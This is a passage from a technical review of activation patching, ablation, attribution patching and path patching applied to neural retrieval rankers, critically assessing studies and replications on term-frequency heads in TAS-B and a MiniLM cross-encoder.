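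*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) reports both problems in real data. It uses the same ratio to test circuits, which are sets of components and connections proposed as the mechanism behind a behaviour. It measures performance as the probability of the right answer to a multiple-choice question minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one question, the full model scored −0.04 normally and −0.16 with the key information removed, so a circuit that scored 0.10 received a ratio of 2.15. On another, the full model scored higher without the key information (0.39) than with it (0.17). The circuit scored only 0.09, but its ratio was 1.32, which looks like more than full recovery.

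They proposed a bounded alternative. Applied to a patch, it is

$$1-\min\left(\left|\frac{s_{\text{source}}-s_{\text{patched}}}{s_{\text{source}}-s_{\text{receiving}}}\right|,\,1\right)$$

This measure still gives 0.75 for the first case in the table, but it gives 0 for the very small gap and 0.75 for the overshoot, because it penalises missing the source score on either side. It prevents one pair from dominating the average. However, a patch that lowers the score from 80 to 79 when the source is 84 gets 0, the same as a patch that does nothing, so the measure cannot distinguish components that work against a high score from those with no effect. It also still gives 0.75 for the reversed gap. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff instead used a ratio that Polyakov and colleagues developed for retrieval in 2025, which adjusts for small gaps so that those pairs do not get too much weight.

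### Which score to use

In a bi-encoder, the score is the dot product $q\cdot d$ of the query and document vectors, and a patch to the document side changes only $d$. The patching effect becomes

$$\frac{q\cdot(d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{receiving}})}{q\cdot(d_{\text{source}}-d_{\text{receiving}})}$$

The effect of a patch depends only on the part of the change in $d$ that lies along $q$. Suppose $q=(2,0)$, $d_{\text{receiving}}=(40,10)$ and $d_{\text{source}}=(42,10)$, which give scores of 80 and 84. A patch that moves the document vector to $(41.5,10)$ raises the score from 80 to 83, so its effect is 0.75. Moving the vector to $(40,30)$ instead changes it far more but leaves the score at 80, so the effect is 0.

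That second component may still matter a great deal for a query that points in another direction. The patched document vector does not depend on the query, so a researcher can check this with only one dot product for each further query.

For a cross-encoder, the researcher uses the output score directly. In this kind of model, editing the document also changes activations at the query's positions, so the researcher can patch those too.

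For a language model that answers "yes" or "no", Liu and colleagues replaced $s$ in the patching effect with the difference between the logits of the two answers, $\text{logit}(\text{yes})-\text{logit}(\text{no})$. A logit is the model's raw score for a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. A component that raises both logits equally, perhaps because it only signals that an answer should come next, does not change this difference.

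Probabilities are less suitable than logit differences because the same change in logits can shift a probability by very different amounts. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 takes the probability of "yes" from 27% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 6 takes the probability from 98.2% to 99.8%. The choice of metric can also change which components a study finds. Zhang and Nanda looked for two attention heads in GPT-2 small that were known to reduce the model's preference for the correct answer. When they patched between prompts with swapped words, they found both heads using the logit difference but only one using the probability.

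A patch that merely damages the model and makes it less certain will also move the logit difference towards "yes", because the receiving run usually favours "no" strongly. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

### A higher score may not change the rank

Search users see the order of documents rather than their scores, and the patching effect does not depend on the other documents. Suppose, again with invented scores, that document A competes with two others whose scores stay the same throughout.

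| Document | Receiving run | Patched run | Source run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor 1 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Document A | 80 | 83 | 84 |
| Competitor 2 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Rank of document A | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The patch restores three quarters of the score gap but does not change document A's rank. If competitor 1 had scored 82, the same patch would have put document A first. If competitor 1 had scored 90, even the full effect of the extra word would not have changed the order.

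Measuring the change in rank instead would create other problems. Several components usually contribute to a score, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that a measure with thresholds can miss an important component that falls just short of one, or attribute the whole effect to the component that crosses it. It is better to use the score to locate components and then check whether the changes are large enough to matter. One way to check is to use MacAvaney and colleagues' threshold, the median gap between neighbouring documents in the top ten.

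### Ablation as a second test

Patching finds components that respond to the difference between two documents. Ablation removes a component's contribution to test whether the ranker depends on it. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, while mean ablation sets it to an average, which Chen and colleagues took over all the documents for a query.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can give different results. Suppose a head always adds between 4.8 and 5.2 in some direction, and the later layers have adapted to receiving about 5. Setting the output to zero removes both the variation between documents and the constant 5, so the score may change simply because the later layers receive a value that did not occur in training. Mean ablation keeps the 5 and removes only the variation. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it somewhat more principled for this reason, and *reward-lens* also warns that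 zero ablation in particular can produce activations outside the model's normal range.

Ablation is a useful check on heads found by patching, especially with different data. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) patched the heads of language-model rankers, then ablated either the one or the ten with the largest effects. It tested the ablated models on relevance judgments and on ranking, using a separate set of queries for ranking to see whether the heads mattered beyond the data used to find them.

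Small ablation effects need careful interpretation. In Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff's study, mean ablation of the heads they had identified reduced the score gaps between gendered versions overall, but not the largest gaps between gendered and neutral versions. In those pairs, the neutral word also occurred in the query, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?" They took this as a sign that the heads carry word matching as well as gender. The ablation result alone doesn't establish that, because ablating heads that carried the match should have narrowed the gap. It suggests that other components carry much of the word matching, although the heads' attention to query words supports a role for them too.

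### How many runs it takes

TAS-B has 72 heads, so patching each head once takes 72 patched runs plus the source and receiving runs, or 74 runs per pair. For the roughly 10,000 injected pairs, the total is about 740,000 runs. Patching each head at each position of an 80-token document would take 5,760 patched runs per pair.

Liu and colleagues did most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads in 32 layers. Patching each head once takes 1,026 runs per pair, and patching it separately at each of their four groups of positions takes 4,098. For 100 pairs, the separate patches bring the total to 409,800 runs of a model with more than a hundred times as many parameters as TAS-B. They limited each experiment to 100 queries because of the computation involved.

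Patching every neuron individually is infeasible. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Attribution patching avoids a separate run for each component. It uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each number in an activation changes slightly. For a component with activation $a$, the estimated change in score is

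$$\hat\Delta=(a_{\text{source}}-a_{\text{receiving}})\cdot\nabla_a s\,\big|_{a=a_{\text{receiving}}}$$

Dividing this by the score gap gives an estimated patching effect. A single backward pass, which is also how training computes gradients, gives the gradient for every component, so two ordinary runs and one backward pass can replace the 1,026 runs for a pair.

The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the receiving activation and the source activation. Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which this assumption is so wrong that an important component looks unimportant.

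One failure of the gradient approximation occurs when attention is saturated, meaning that a head gives a token almost all or almost none of its attention. Suppose the weight on "snowfall" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, $z$ is −6 in the receiving run and 0 in the source run, and the score rises in proportion to the weight. The weight rises from 0.002 to 0.5. The curve is nearly flat at $z=-6$, so the gradient predicts a rise of only 0.015, about 3% of the real change. Kramár and colleagues solved this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after them. Doing this for all heads together takes less computation than two extra runs.

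The other problem arises when a component raises the score directly but lowers it by about as much through later layers. A small error in estimating either effect can then make the total appear close to zero. The proposed remedy is to recompute the gradients once for each layer, blocking the route through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

They recommend using attribution patching to estimate each component's effect, then patching the components with the largest estimates. This reveals which of those estimates were too high, but not which components were left out because their estimates were too low. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components to bound the size of any missed effect.

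Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the rest of the network. Earlier fixes dealt with curvature at or next to the patched component, that is, with how quickly the gradient itself changes there. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole path from the component to the output was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with the local value. Correcting for local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They therefore added the second-order term for the whole network:

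$$\hat\Delta_{2}=\nabla_a s\cdot\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta,\qquad \delta=a_{\text{source}}-a_{\text{receiving}}$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the activation. A second backward pass computes the product $H\delta$ directly, without building $H$. When $\delta$ is large, the researcher can divide it into several steps and recalculate both terms at each one. In the attention example, the second-order term raises the estimate from 3% to 12% of the true change, and using three steps raises it to 90%.

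Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with exact patches on text-completion tasks. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to".

| Model and task | First-order | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
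|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works very well on some tasks and hardly at all on factual recall. For Pythia, the single step overshot and more than doubled the error. The errors can also affect which heads a researcher investigates. In GPT-2, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

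Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for the one-step correction and one ordinary run for an exact patch. Exact patching is therefore simpler when only a few heads are in doubt. Zhang and Wang's diagnosis seems more useful for ranking research than the correction, because it explains why a small gradient estimate is weak evidence that a head does not matter.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, used exact patches to correct gradient estimates. Within one prompt, many of these estimates err in the same direction, so they patched a representative sample of components, took the median error and added it to the estimates for all the components they had not patched. They spent the rest of their budget on patching the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17%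 to 26% compared with spending the same computing time only on the largest estimates. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction made the measured effects more accurate but did not help much in finding the right components.

Errors also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues learned each head's typical error from a few prompts and used it to correct the head's average effect over many others. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but increased it by 52% for one model on the names task. Where the correction helped, they estimated that it would save more computation than it used after 500 to 2,700 prompts. A study with 10,000 document pairs could therefore benefit if rankers' errors recur in the same way, which these experiments did not test. A study with 100 pairs would do better to patch the most promising heads directly.

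## Term frequency in a bi-encoder, and two replications

Chen and colleagues chose TAS-B for their 2024 study because it ranks well and is small enough to keep the number of patched runs manageable. They wanted to know which parts of the model raise a document's score when the document gains one more occurrence of a query word, so they patched whole token positions first, then single heads. After publication they found a bug in their plotting code and released a corrected version. The correction changed some results on token positions but not the list of important heads.

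### From the added word to [CLS]

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues patched the residual stream at the start of each layer, one token position at a time. They averaged the effects by token type, keeping the added word separate from its occurrences already in the document.

In the early layers, patching had its effect at the occurrences of the chosen word. In layers 4 and 5, the last two, the effect moved to [CLS], the token whose final vector TAS-B compares with the query's vector.

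The setup guarantees part of this result. If an added word changes the score, the effect must start at that word, the only token that differs, and end at [CLS]. The experiment adds information about when the signal moves and whether it passes through other tokens on the way.

In the original plots of that route, the existing occurrences surprisingly seemed to matter more than the added one. When Chen and colleagues added the word at the start of the document instead, the importance shifted to the added occurrence. They suggested that TAS-B stores most of its term-frequency information in the first occurrence of a word. In the corrected plots, which are less striking, both the added and the existing occurrences carry the signal when the word is added at the end, but only the added one does when it is added at the start.

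The attention weights also suggest that several occurrences share the information. In a BERT-type model, each token can attend to both earlier and later tokens, and Chen and colleagues found that the added word and the earlier occurrences attend to each other.

### Four heads that restore the whole gap

Patching the heads one at a time singled out 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8. Chen and colleagues report that these heads restored more than the entire score gap.

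Four effects of that size cannot be separate shares of one gap, because they would add up to more than four times the gap. The effects may overlap partly because the heads form a chain. Patching 0.9 changes the input to the later heads, so its measured effect includes the resulting changes in their output. But a chain alone does not explain how a single head's effect can exceed the gap. Something else in the source run must offset part of that head's contribution, and Chen and colleagues did find other heads that lowered the score when patched. They left for future work the patching of several heads together, which would show how the contributions combine.

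As a second test, they ablated the four heads, and performance dropped considerably with both zero and mean ablation. This is good evidence that TAS-B depends on these heads, but weaker evidence that it uses them for term frequency, since every later layer reads what heads in layers 0 and 1 add to the residual stream. Ablating four other heads from the same layers would be a useful comparison.

Chen and colleagues also split the documents for each query by rank. Patching the four heads had a large positive effect in the top 10% and almost none in the bottom 10%. They concluded that the heads amplify an existing relevance signal but do not create one on their own.

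A simpler possibility is that highly ranked documents are more likely to contain "snowfall" already, and a head that detects repetition can respond to an added "snowfall" only in those documents that do. Every document in the comparison included at least one query word, but in a low-ranked document that word might be "average" or "NYC". Comparing high-ranked and low-ranked documents that all already contained the injected word could test this.

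Most of the replacement pairs were identical, but the same reasoning may also help explain why they revealed no important heads. If "snowfall" occurs only once in a document, replacing it removes no repetition, so a head that detects repetition has nothing to respond to in either version.

### What the four heads might do

Chen and colleagues proposed that the four heads work in two groups. In their account, heads 0.9 and 1.6 detect duplicate tokens and write a term-frequency signal into the residual stream. Heads 2.3 and 3.8 then combine this signal with others into a broader representation of relevance spread across the document. The evidence comes from the added word's attention pattern and from patching each head at one type of token. The table uses the corrected patching results.

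| Head | What the added word attends to | Effect of patching one token type | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Other occurrences of the word | Raises the score at the added word | Detects duplicates |
| 1.6 | Other occurrences, and partly the separator | Raises the score at existing occurrences | Detects duplicates |
| 2.3 | Mainly the separator | Lowers the score at existing occurrences | Combines signals |
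| 3.8 | Not other occurrences | Raises the score at [CLS] and at existing occurrences | Combines signals |

The case for duplicate detection is fairly strong, because the attention patterns and the patching results agree. The role of the other two heads is much less certain. In the original version, the early heads recovered more than 75% of the gap at the duplicate tokens alone, whereas the middle heads recovered less than half at any single token type. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that patching separates the groups less clearly after the correction, and they base the distinction mainly on attention.

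But they measured attention from the added word, and head 3.8 has its effect at [CLS] and the existing occurrences. Learning what that head does would require looking at what it attends to from those positions. Head 2.3 is even stranger, because patching it everywhere raises the score while patching it at the existing occurrences lowers it.

Attention to the separator is also hard to interpret. Earlier work on BERT described it as a way for a head to do nothing, because the separator has little content to pass on. Chen and colleagues observed that in the early layers, unimportant words attend heavily to the separator while repeated relevant words do not. This fits the earlier account for most of the document, but it does not explain how a head that mainly attends to the separator, such as 2.3, could strongly affect the score.

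They did not test whether the early heads feed the middle ones. Path patching from 0.9 to 3.8, for example, would do this.

### Detecting repetition without the query

TAS-B encodes a document without access to the query, so none of the four heads can compare "snowfall" in document A with "snowfall" in the query. They can respond only to the word appearing twice in the document, and their output is the same whatever the query is. The researchers label words as query words or other words in their analysis, and the encoder doesn't receive those labels.

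Head 0.9 needs very little information to detect a repeated word. At the start of layer 0, each token's vector depends only on the word and its position, so two occurrences of "snowfall" have similar vectors. If the head's matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ give similar vectors a high score, the two occurrences will attend to each other. Such a head should respond the same way to a second "year" in document A.

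The query affects the score only through its dot product with the document vector. A patch that raises the score by three points for "average snowfall nyc" might therefore leave it unchanged for "tallest building nyc", or even lower it, although the change to the document vector is the same for both queries.

A useful signal must therefore identify the repeated word. If the heads signalled only that some word was repeated, the document vector would move in the same direction for "snowfall" and for "year", which could not favour queries about snowfall in particular. A researcher could test this by injecting a second "year" into document A. Heads 0.9 and 1.6 should respond much as they do to "snowfall", but the score for "average snowfall nyc" should hardly rise.

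BM25 counts matches between query and document, whereas TAS-B produces a document vector in which a repeated word can have more influence. The word raises the score if the query's vector points in a similar direction.

### Which heads carry the signal to [CLS]

Chen and colleagues found no single head in layers 4 and 5 that restored the gap, although a few in layer 4 had moderate positive effects. They suggested that TAS-B has largely finished computing relevance by these layers, so individual heads no longer have a decisive effect.

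This explanation must be incomplete, because the signal moves to [CLS] in these layers and only attention heads move information between positions. More likely, several heads move the signal together, so replacing one of them restores little. Chen and colleagues mention this possibility.

Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff later applied path patching to the same model, TAS-B, using documents with gendered and neutral wording. They traced the score difference to late heads 5.3 and 5.11, which receive information from heads 4.1, 4.5 and 4.10. They describe these heads as carrying both gender and term-matching signals. The same heads may well carry the effect of a repeated "snowfall", but the experiment did not vary term frequency.

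### The same heads when the word comes first

The 2024 study covered one model, one language and mainly one kind of edit. Vast and colleagues consider generalisation to other models and datasets an overlooked question in such work. Two teams at the University of Amsterdam have since repeated and extended the TAS-B experiments, though both kept the same model.

Savolainen and colleagues used the pairs the original team supplied. With the added word at the end of the document, they found that the signal moved from the word's occurrences to [CLS], as before. In layer 4, the signal was somewhat stronger at the added word than at [CLS], whereas in the original plots the two were about equal. When they patched single heads on the top 10% of documents, heads 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 stood out again, with slightly different values.

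Savolainen and colleagues then patched the heads on pairs with the word at the start, for which the 2024 paper had not reported results. Most effects were close to zero. Of all 72 heads, the three with the lowest effects were among the four that had stood out when the word came last.

This is a serious problem for the claim that the four heads encode TFC1. The axiom does not mention position, and an extra query word tends to raise TAS-B's scores more at the start of a document than at the end. If these heads were the general mechanism for term frequency, they should matter at least as much at the start as at the end.

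The heads may still detect duplicates in both cases. Head 0.9 can connect the two occurrences of "snowfall" whichever one the researcher added. But the effect of that connection on the score changes, and seems to depend on the positions of the words or on what other components contribute. "Detects a repeated word" therefore describes these heads better than "raises the score for a repeated word".

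### Spanish, Chinese and document length

Savolainen and colleagues also tested Spanish and Chinese, using the multilingual version of MS MARCO. They added the word in the same way and kept the 100 queries with the largest relative change in score. The results by token position resembled those for English. The exception was Spanish, where the added word and [CLS] had slightly smaller effects and existing occurrences of the word had almost none. They took this as evidence that how the model stores term frequency generalises across languages.

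The similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, because the effect has to start at the added word and end at [CLS] in any language. Comparing the heads is a more demanding test, and no head had a large effect in either language, wherever the word was added.

Savolainen and colleagues suggest that TAS-B has no clear attention patterns for other languages because it was pretrained in English. Tokenization may also contribute, since an English tokenizer often splits a Spanish word into several pieces. A repeated word then becomes a repeated sequence, which one duplicate-token head may not handle the way it handles a single repeated token. These results show that the four heads are not important for repetition in general, but they provide little evidence about a bi-encoder trained on Spanish or Chinese.

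To study document length, they used the documents doubled with "guantanamo" tokens and the baselines doubled with padding. Patching had an effect only at [CLS] in the later layers, so they concluded that TAS-B stores length information there.

This conclusion may also be an artifact of the setup. Dozens of tokens differ between the two versions, so replacing one of them can close only a small part of the gap. Other tokens normally don't attend to padding, so copying activations into the padded positions may have no effect. But [CLS] has to carry the whole difference by the final layer, whether the cause is length, repetition or the new topic.

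No head stood out on the length pairs as the four heads had for term frequency. When the extra tokens were at the end, almost every head had a small positive effect. When they were at the start, two heads stood out with positive effects and two with negative effects, but all four effects were well below those in the original study. TAS-B may respond to length through many small contributions, or the pairs may mix several causes that involve different heads.

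### Correcting the filler token

Van Marken and Petcu repeated the TFC1 experiment with the filler token in the position specified in the 2024 paper. This moved most of the importance from the existing occurrences to the added word, although the existing ones kept some influence.

It is easy to see how a misplaced filler could produce the earlier result. Suppose the extra "snowfall" stands at the end of one copy of document A, but the filler stands at the start of the other:

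- Perturbed document: "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC. snowfall"
- Misaligned baseline: "a The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC."

Every original word is now one position later in the baseline. The existing "snowfall" is the third word of the perturbed document, but the third word of the baseline is "average". Copying the third position before layer 0 turns the baseline into "a The snowfall snowfall is 75 cm...". The patch creates a second "snowfall" near the start, where added words have the largest effect. The researcher would then mistakenly attribute the higher score to the existing occurrence.

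With the correct baseline, heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 still stood out for the top 10% of documents and had minimal effects for the bottom 10%. Head 3.8 no longer stood out. Savolainen and colleagues had found all four heads using the original team's data, so the same misalignment may explain why they also found head 3.8.

When van Marken and Petcu put the word at the start, copying the same three heads' outputs from the document with the extra word lowered the score, even though the word itself raised it. This strengthens Savolainen and colleagues' result, because the heads not only lose their importance when the word comes first but also counteract the increase. Other parts of TAS-B must therefore raise the score by more than these heads lower it.

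The attention patterns, however, were similar for both positions. Heads 0.9 and 1.6 mostly attended from the added word to its other occurrences, while head 2.3 shifted its attention to a special token. Van Marken and Petcu identify this token as [CLS] in their text but as the separator in their figure caption, as Chen and colleagues had. The role of head 2.3 therefore remains unclear, although both replications reproduced its effect at the end of a document.

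### Repeating the word up to eleven times

Van Marken and Petcu next tested whether TAS-B follows TFC2, the axiom of diminishing returns, using their pairs with $K$ and $K+1$ added copies of a query word.

Even without patching, the scores show a limit to TFC1. One more copy lowered the score in about 8% of pairs at $K=1$ and in 39% at $K=10$. This share rose steeply at first and then levelled off, although the paper places the plateau at $K=10$ in one passage and at $K=50$ in another. In preliminary runs up to $K=50$, the gain from another copy was below 0.5% once $K$ exceeded 10. These results are reasonable evidence that additional copies have diminishing returns for TAS-B's scores.

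For the patching experiments, van Marken and Petcu removed all pairs in which the extra copy lowered the score. This makes the ratios easier to read, but the results for different values of $K$ then come from different documents. About 92% of pairs remain at $K=1$ and 61% at $K=10$. The filter also discards some of the clearest cases of diminishing returns. If the second copy of a word raises a score by two points and the third lowers it by one, the document breaks TFC1 but satisfies the inequality in TFC2.

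At $K=1$, the added copies still carried much of the signal. At $K=3$, importance had moved to the existing occurrences and other query words, and from $K=5$ onwards, only other query words had a positive effect. Van Marken and Petcu interpret this as a shift towards documents with a greater variety of query words.

Some of these values are hard to reconcile with the method. The reported effects for the added copies are negative in the first layers. Before layer 0, however, the two documents differ in only one of those copies, so patching it must close the whole gap. Averaging it with the other copies can make the effect smaller but not negative. If the negative values include layer 0, the two documents are probably misaligned again.

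The heads involved also differed from those for TFC1. Heads 1.0 and 1.9 had strong negative effects for both high-ranked and low-ranked documents, while 0.9 and 1.6 had mostly positive effects. A plausible explanation is that 1.0 and 1.9 limit the reward for repetition. If so, ablating them should make the gains from further copies shrink more slowly.

Van Marken and Petcu instead examined how the size of the effects changes with $K$. For the top 10% of documents, they averaged the absolute effects of each pair of heads and fitted a curve of the form $a\log K+b$:

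| Heads | $a$ | $b$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.9 | 6.47 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 and 1.6 | 2.75 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation that the curve explains. Since a logarithm grows more slowly than any rising straight line, they concluded that the heads behave consistently with TFC2.

The fits do not support this conclusion well. They cover only values up to $K=5$, beyond which the effects fluctuate, so each curve has two free parameters and at most five points. A straight line through five points that lie exactly on a logarithmic curve from $K=1$ to $K=5$ still has an $R^2$ of 0.95, so the value of 0.92 for heads 0.9 and 1.6 is no reason to prefer a logarithm to a line. Taking absolute values also hides that one pair of heads mostly raises the score while the other lowers it.

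A more basic problem is that the patching effect is divided by the gain from each extra word, so diminishing returns alone can make the effect grow. The following example uses invented gaps and assumes that patching a head always changes the score by exactly one point.

| Copies, $K$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Change from the patch | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
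| Patching effect | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.54 | 1.67 |

A logarithmic curve fits the bottom row with an $R^2$ above 0.99, although the head does not change with $K$. To show that particular heads cause diminishing returns, a study would have to report the raw change in score and follow the same documents across all values of $K$.

### MechIR and a less selective sample

Chen and colleagues had to adapt their own code for TAS-B because the standard tool for such experiments, the Python library TransformerLens, was made for decoder-only language models. MechIR extends TransformerLens's functions to rankers. According to Parry and colleagues, the package loads a ranker and makes its internal activations accessible. A user supplies a function that edits a text, for example by appending a query word, and MechIR builds the pairs from standard retrieval datasets. It can patch the residual stream,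 attention outputs and MLP outputs at individual positions, or single heads at one position or all positions, and it plots the results.

According to Parry and colleagues, the current release of MechIR, 0.2.0, covers four kinds of model: bi-encoders, cross-encoders with a scoring layer, rankers built on the encoder-decoder model T5, and decoder language models such as Qwen3-Reranker. For a T5 or decoder ranker, MechIR calculates the score from the logits of two answer tokens. The package can also attach sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into simpler features, but its developers have not yet tested this. Path patching was only planned in 2025, and Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff added it themselves for their gender study.

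The package makes it easier to repeat an experiment on another model, but the user still has to design suitable pairs. The package will run a patch even if the edit does not change the score in the expected direction.

Parry and colleagues demonstrated MechIR by patching the heads of one bi-encoder and one cross-encoder. They sampled 1,000 texts across relevance grades from the 2019 and 2020 editions of TREC Deep Learning, a shared evaluation for ranking systems. For TFC1 they added random query words, and for TDC they added the query words with the highest IDF.

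In the cross-encoder, several heads, most of them in the final layers, responded consistently to the added words. The rarer words had slightly larger effects, including some strong ones in the middle layers.

The bi-encoder's response was diffuse, with no single head having a strong effect. The late heads that responded to random query words were different from those that responded to high-IDF ones. The early layers often lowered the score when a word was added, but Parry and colleagues could not tell whether word matching or the word's position caused this.

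They find the diffuse pattern unsurprising because query and document words do not interact in a bi-encoder. But words within the document do interact, and in TAS-B that was enough for four heads to stand out. Low relevance cannot explain the difference either, since the plotted results come from texts that human assessors judged highly relevant.

The choice of queries is a more likely reason. Chen and colleagues kept only the most responsive queries, whereas Parry and colleagues sampled texts regardless of the size of the response. The prominent heads may be specific to how TAS-B handles unusually influential words. The position of the added words could also matter, since it strongly affected the heads in both replications. One model of each type is also too few to attribute the contrast between diffuse and concentrated effects to the architecture.

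### Which claims held up

The table lists the main claims about TAS-B from 2024 and the results of repeating the test under other conditions.

| Claim | Original data, word at the end (Savolainen and colleagues) | Corrected filler, word at the end (van Marken and Petcu) | Word at the start (both teams) | Spanish and Chinese (Savolainen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal reaches [CLS] in layers 4 and 5 | Held | Held | Held | Held |
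| Existing occurrences carry part of the signal | Held | Held, but the added word matters more | Failed | Mostly failed in Spanish |
| Heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 raise the score | Held | Held | Failed | Failed |
| Head 3.8 raises the score | Held | Failed | Failed | Failed |

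## Tracing the route from word match to score in a cross-encoder

Patching single heads in TAS-B identified several that affect the score, but could not show whether one head feeds another. After a head's output is copied into another run, every later layer recomputes, so the measured effect combines all the routes from that head to the score. Path patching measures a single route. In *Pathway to Relevance*, the conference version of their cross-encoder study, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) used path patching to trace an added query word from the input to the score. They concluded that the model computes a semantic variant of BM25.

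### Patching a single route

Suppose an early head E responds to the added word "snowfall", and a later head L receives E's output and doubles it. The score is E's output plus three times L's output. Adding the word raises E's output from 0 to 1, which raises L's output from 0 to 2 and the score by 7.

| Intervention | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary patch of E | 7 |
| Ordinary patch of L | 6 |
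| Path patch from E to the score | 1 |
| Path patch from E to L | 6 |

The two ordinary patches add up to 13, almost twice the gap, because both include L's contribution. Along the direct routes to the score, E contributes 1 and L contributes 6, which add up to the gap of 7. Real networks are not linear, so the shares rarely add up this neatly.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced path patching to find the heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences with the right name. The researcher chooses a sender, the component whose influence is in question, and a receiver, which may be a later component or the score itself. Lu and colleagues then run the ranker four times:

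1. Run it on the baseline document and store all activations.
2. Run it on the perturbed document and store all activations.
3. Run it on the baseline document again, but give the sender its output from run 2 and hold every other component at its output from run 1. Recompute only the receiver and store the result.
4. Run it on the baseline document once more with the stored result in the receiver. Let everything after the receiver recompute, and record the score.

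The third run isolates the route. In the example, E changes to 1 while L stays at 0, so L cannot pass the change on and only E's direct contribution reaches the score. If the receiver is the score itself, the fourth run adds nothing because nothing comes after the score.

The receiver can also be just the query, key or value vectors of an attention head. A researcher can therefore test whether an earlier head changes where a later head attends (queries and keys) or what information it moves (values).

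Whether a route counts as direct depends on which activations the researcher freezes. *Interpretability in the Wild* froze the other attention heads but recomputed the MLPs, so a route from a head through an MLP to the receiver still counted as direct. Lu and colleagues describe freezing all other activations, which excludes such routes. A head whose output is useful only after an MLP processes it would therefore look less important in their results.

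Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. They rewrite the network so that each route has its own copy of the input. For two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to what it received, this gives four routes:

$$G=f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0$$

If all four copies are the same text, $G$ is the ordinary output. To test a proposed circuit, the researcher feeds the original text to the routes that supposedly matter and a different text to the rest. If the proposal is right, the output should hardly change.

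Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this demanding test to a common explanation of how a small language model continues a phrase it has already seen. In that explanation, two heads copy the next word and an earlier head helps them find it. The simplest version scored 28.2%, on a scale where 0% means doing no better than ignoring the two copying heads and 100% means matching the model on every example. Adding further routes raised the score to 73.5%. Lu and colleagues patched routes one at a time and tested their complete circuit with a regression instead.

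### Backwards from the score

Lu and colleagues studied ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2, a small BERT-type cross-encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads, trained on MS MARCO. They first made the score the receiver and found the heads with the largest direct effects on it. They then made those heads the receivers and repeated the search one step further back. They used 2,000 random pairs from their TFC1 and STMC1 datasets, in which the perturbed document ends with an extra query word or a word of similar meaning.

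| Group, from last to first | Heads | Proposed role | Counterpart in BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance scoring heads | 10.1, 10.4, 10.7, 10.10 | Collect match signals from the query words into [CLS] | The sum weighted by IDF |
| Query contextualization heads | 8.10, 9.11 | Spread the signals of rare query words to the other query words | None |
| Matching heads | Layers 0 to 3: 0.8, 1.7, 2.1, 3.1; layers 4 and 5: 4.9, 5.7, 5.9; layers 6 and 7: 6.3, 6.5, 7.9; layer 8: 8.0, 8.1, 8.8 | Connect query words with the same or similar words in the document | Term frequency |

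For the query "average snowfall nyc", the proposed route starts in the matching heads, where the query's "snowfall" attends to "snowfall" in the document and takes in a match signal. Heads 8.10 and 9.11 pass some of that signal to "average" and "nyc". In layer 10, [CLS] gathers the signals from all the query words, and the output network turns the [CLS] vector into a score.

The four scoring heads stood out whether the added word was a query word or only a similar one. Across all heads, the direct effects in the two datasets correlated at 0.99. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the model treats exact and semantic matches alike in the final stage. But both edits append one word in the same place, so a component that responds to any extra content word would respond to both. Testing pairs with an unrelated word appended would show how much of the agreement is due to matching.

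The evidence that these heads weight words by rarity comes from their attention. In all four heads, [CLS] attends selectively to the query words, and the correlation between this attention and the words' IDF averages 0.67. The first version of the study, by Lu and colleagues, gives separate figures:

| Head | Correlation of attention with IDF | Average IDF, weighted by attention |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | 0.88 | 2.70 |
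| 10.4 | 0.78 | 2.17 |
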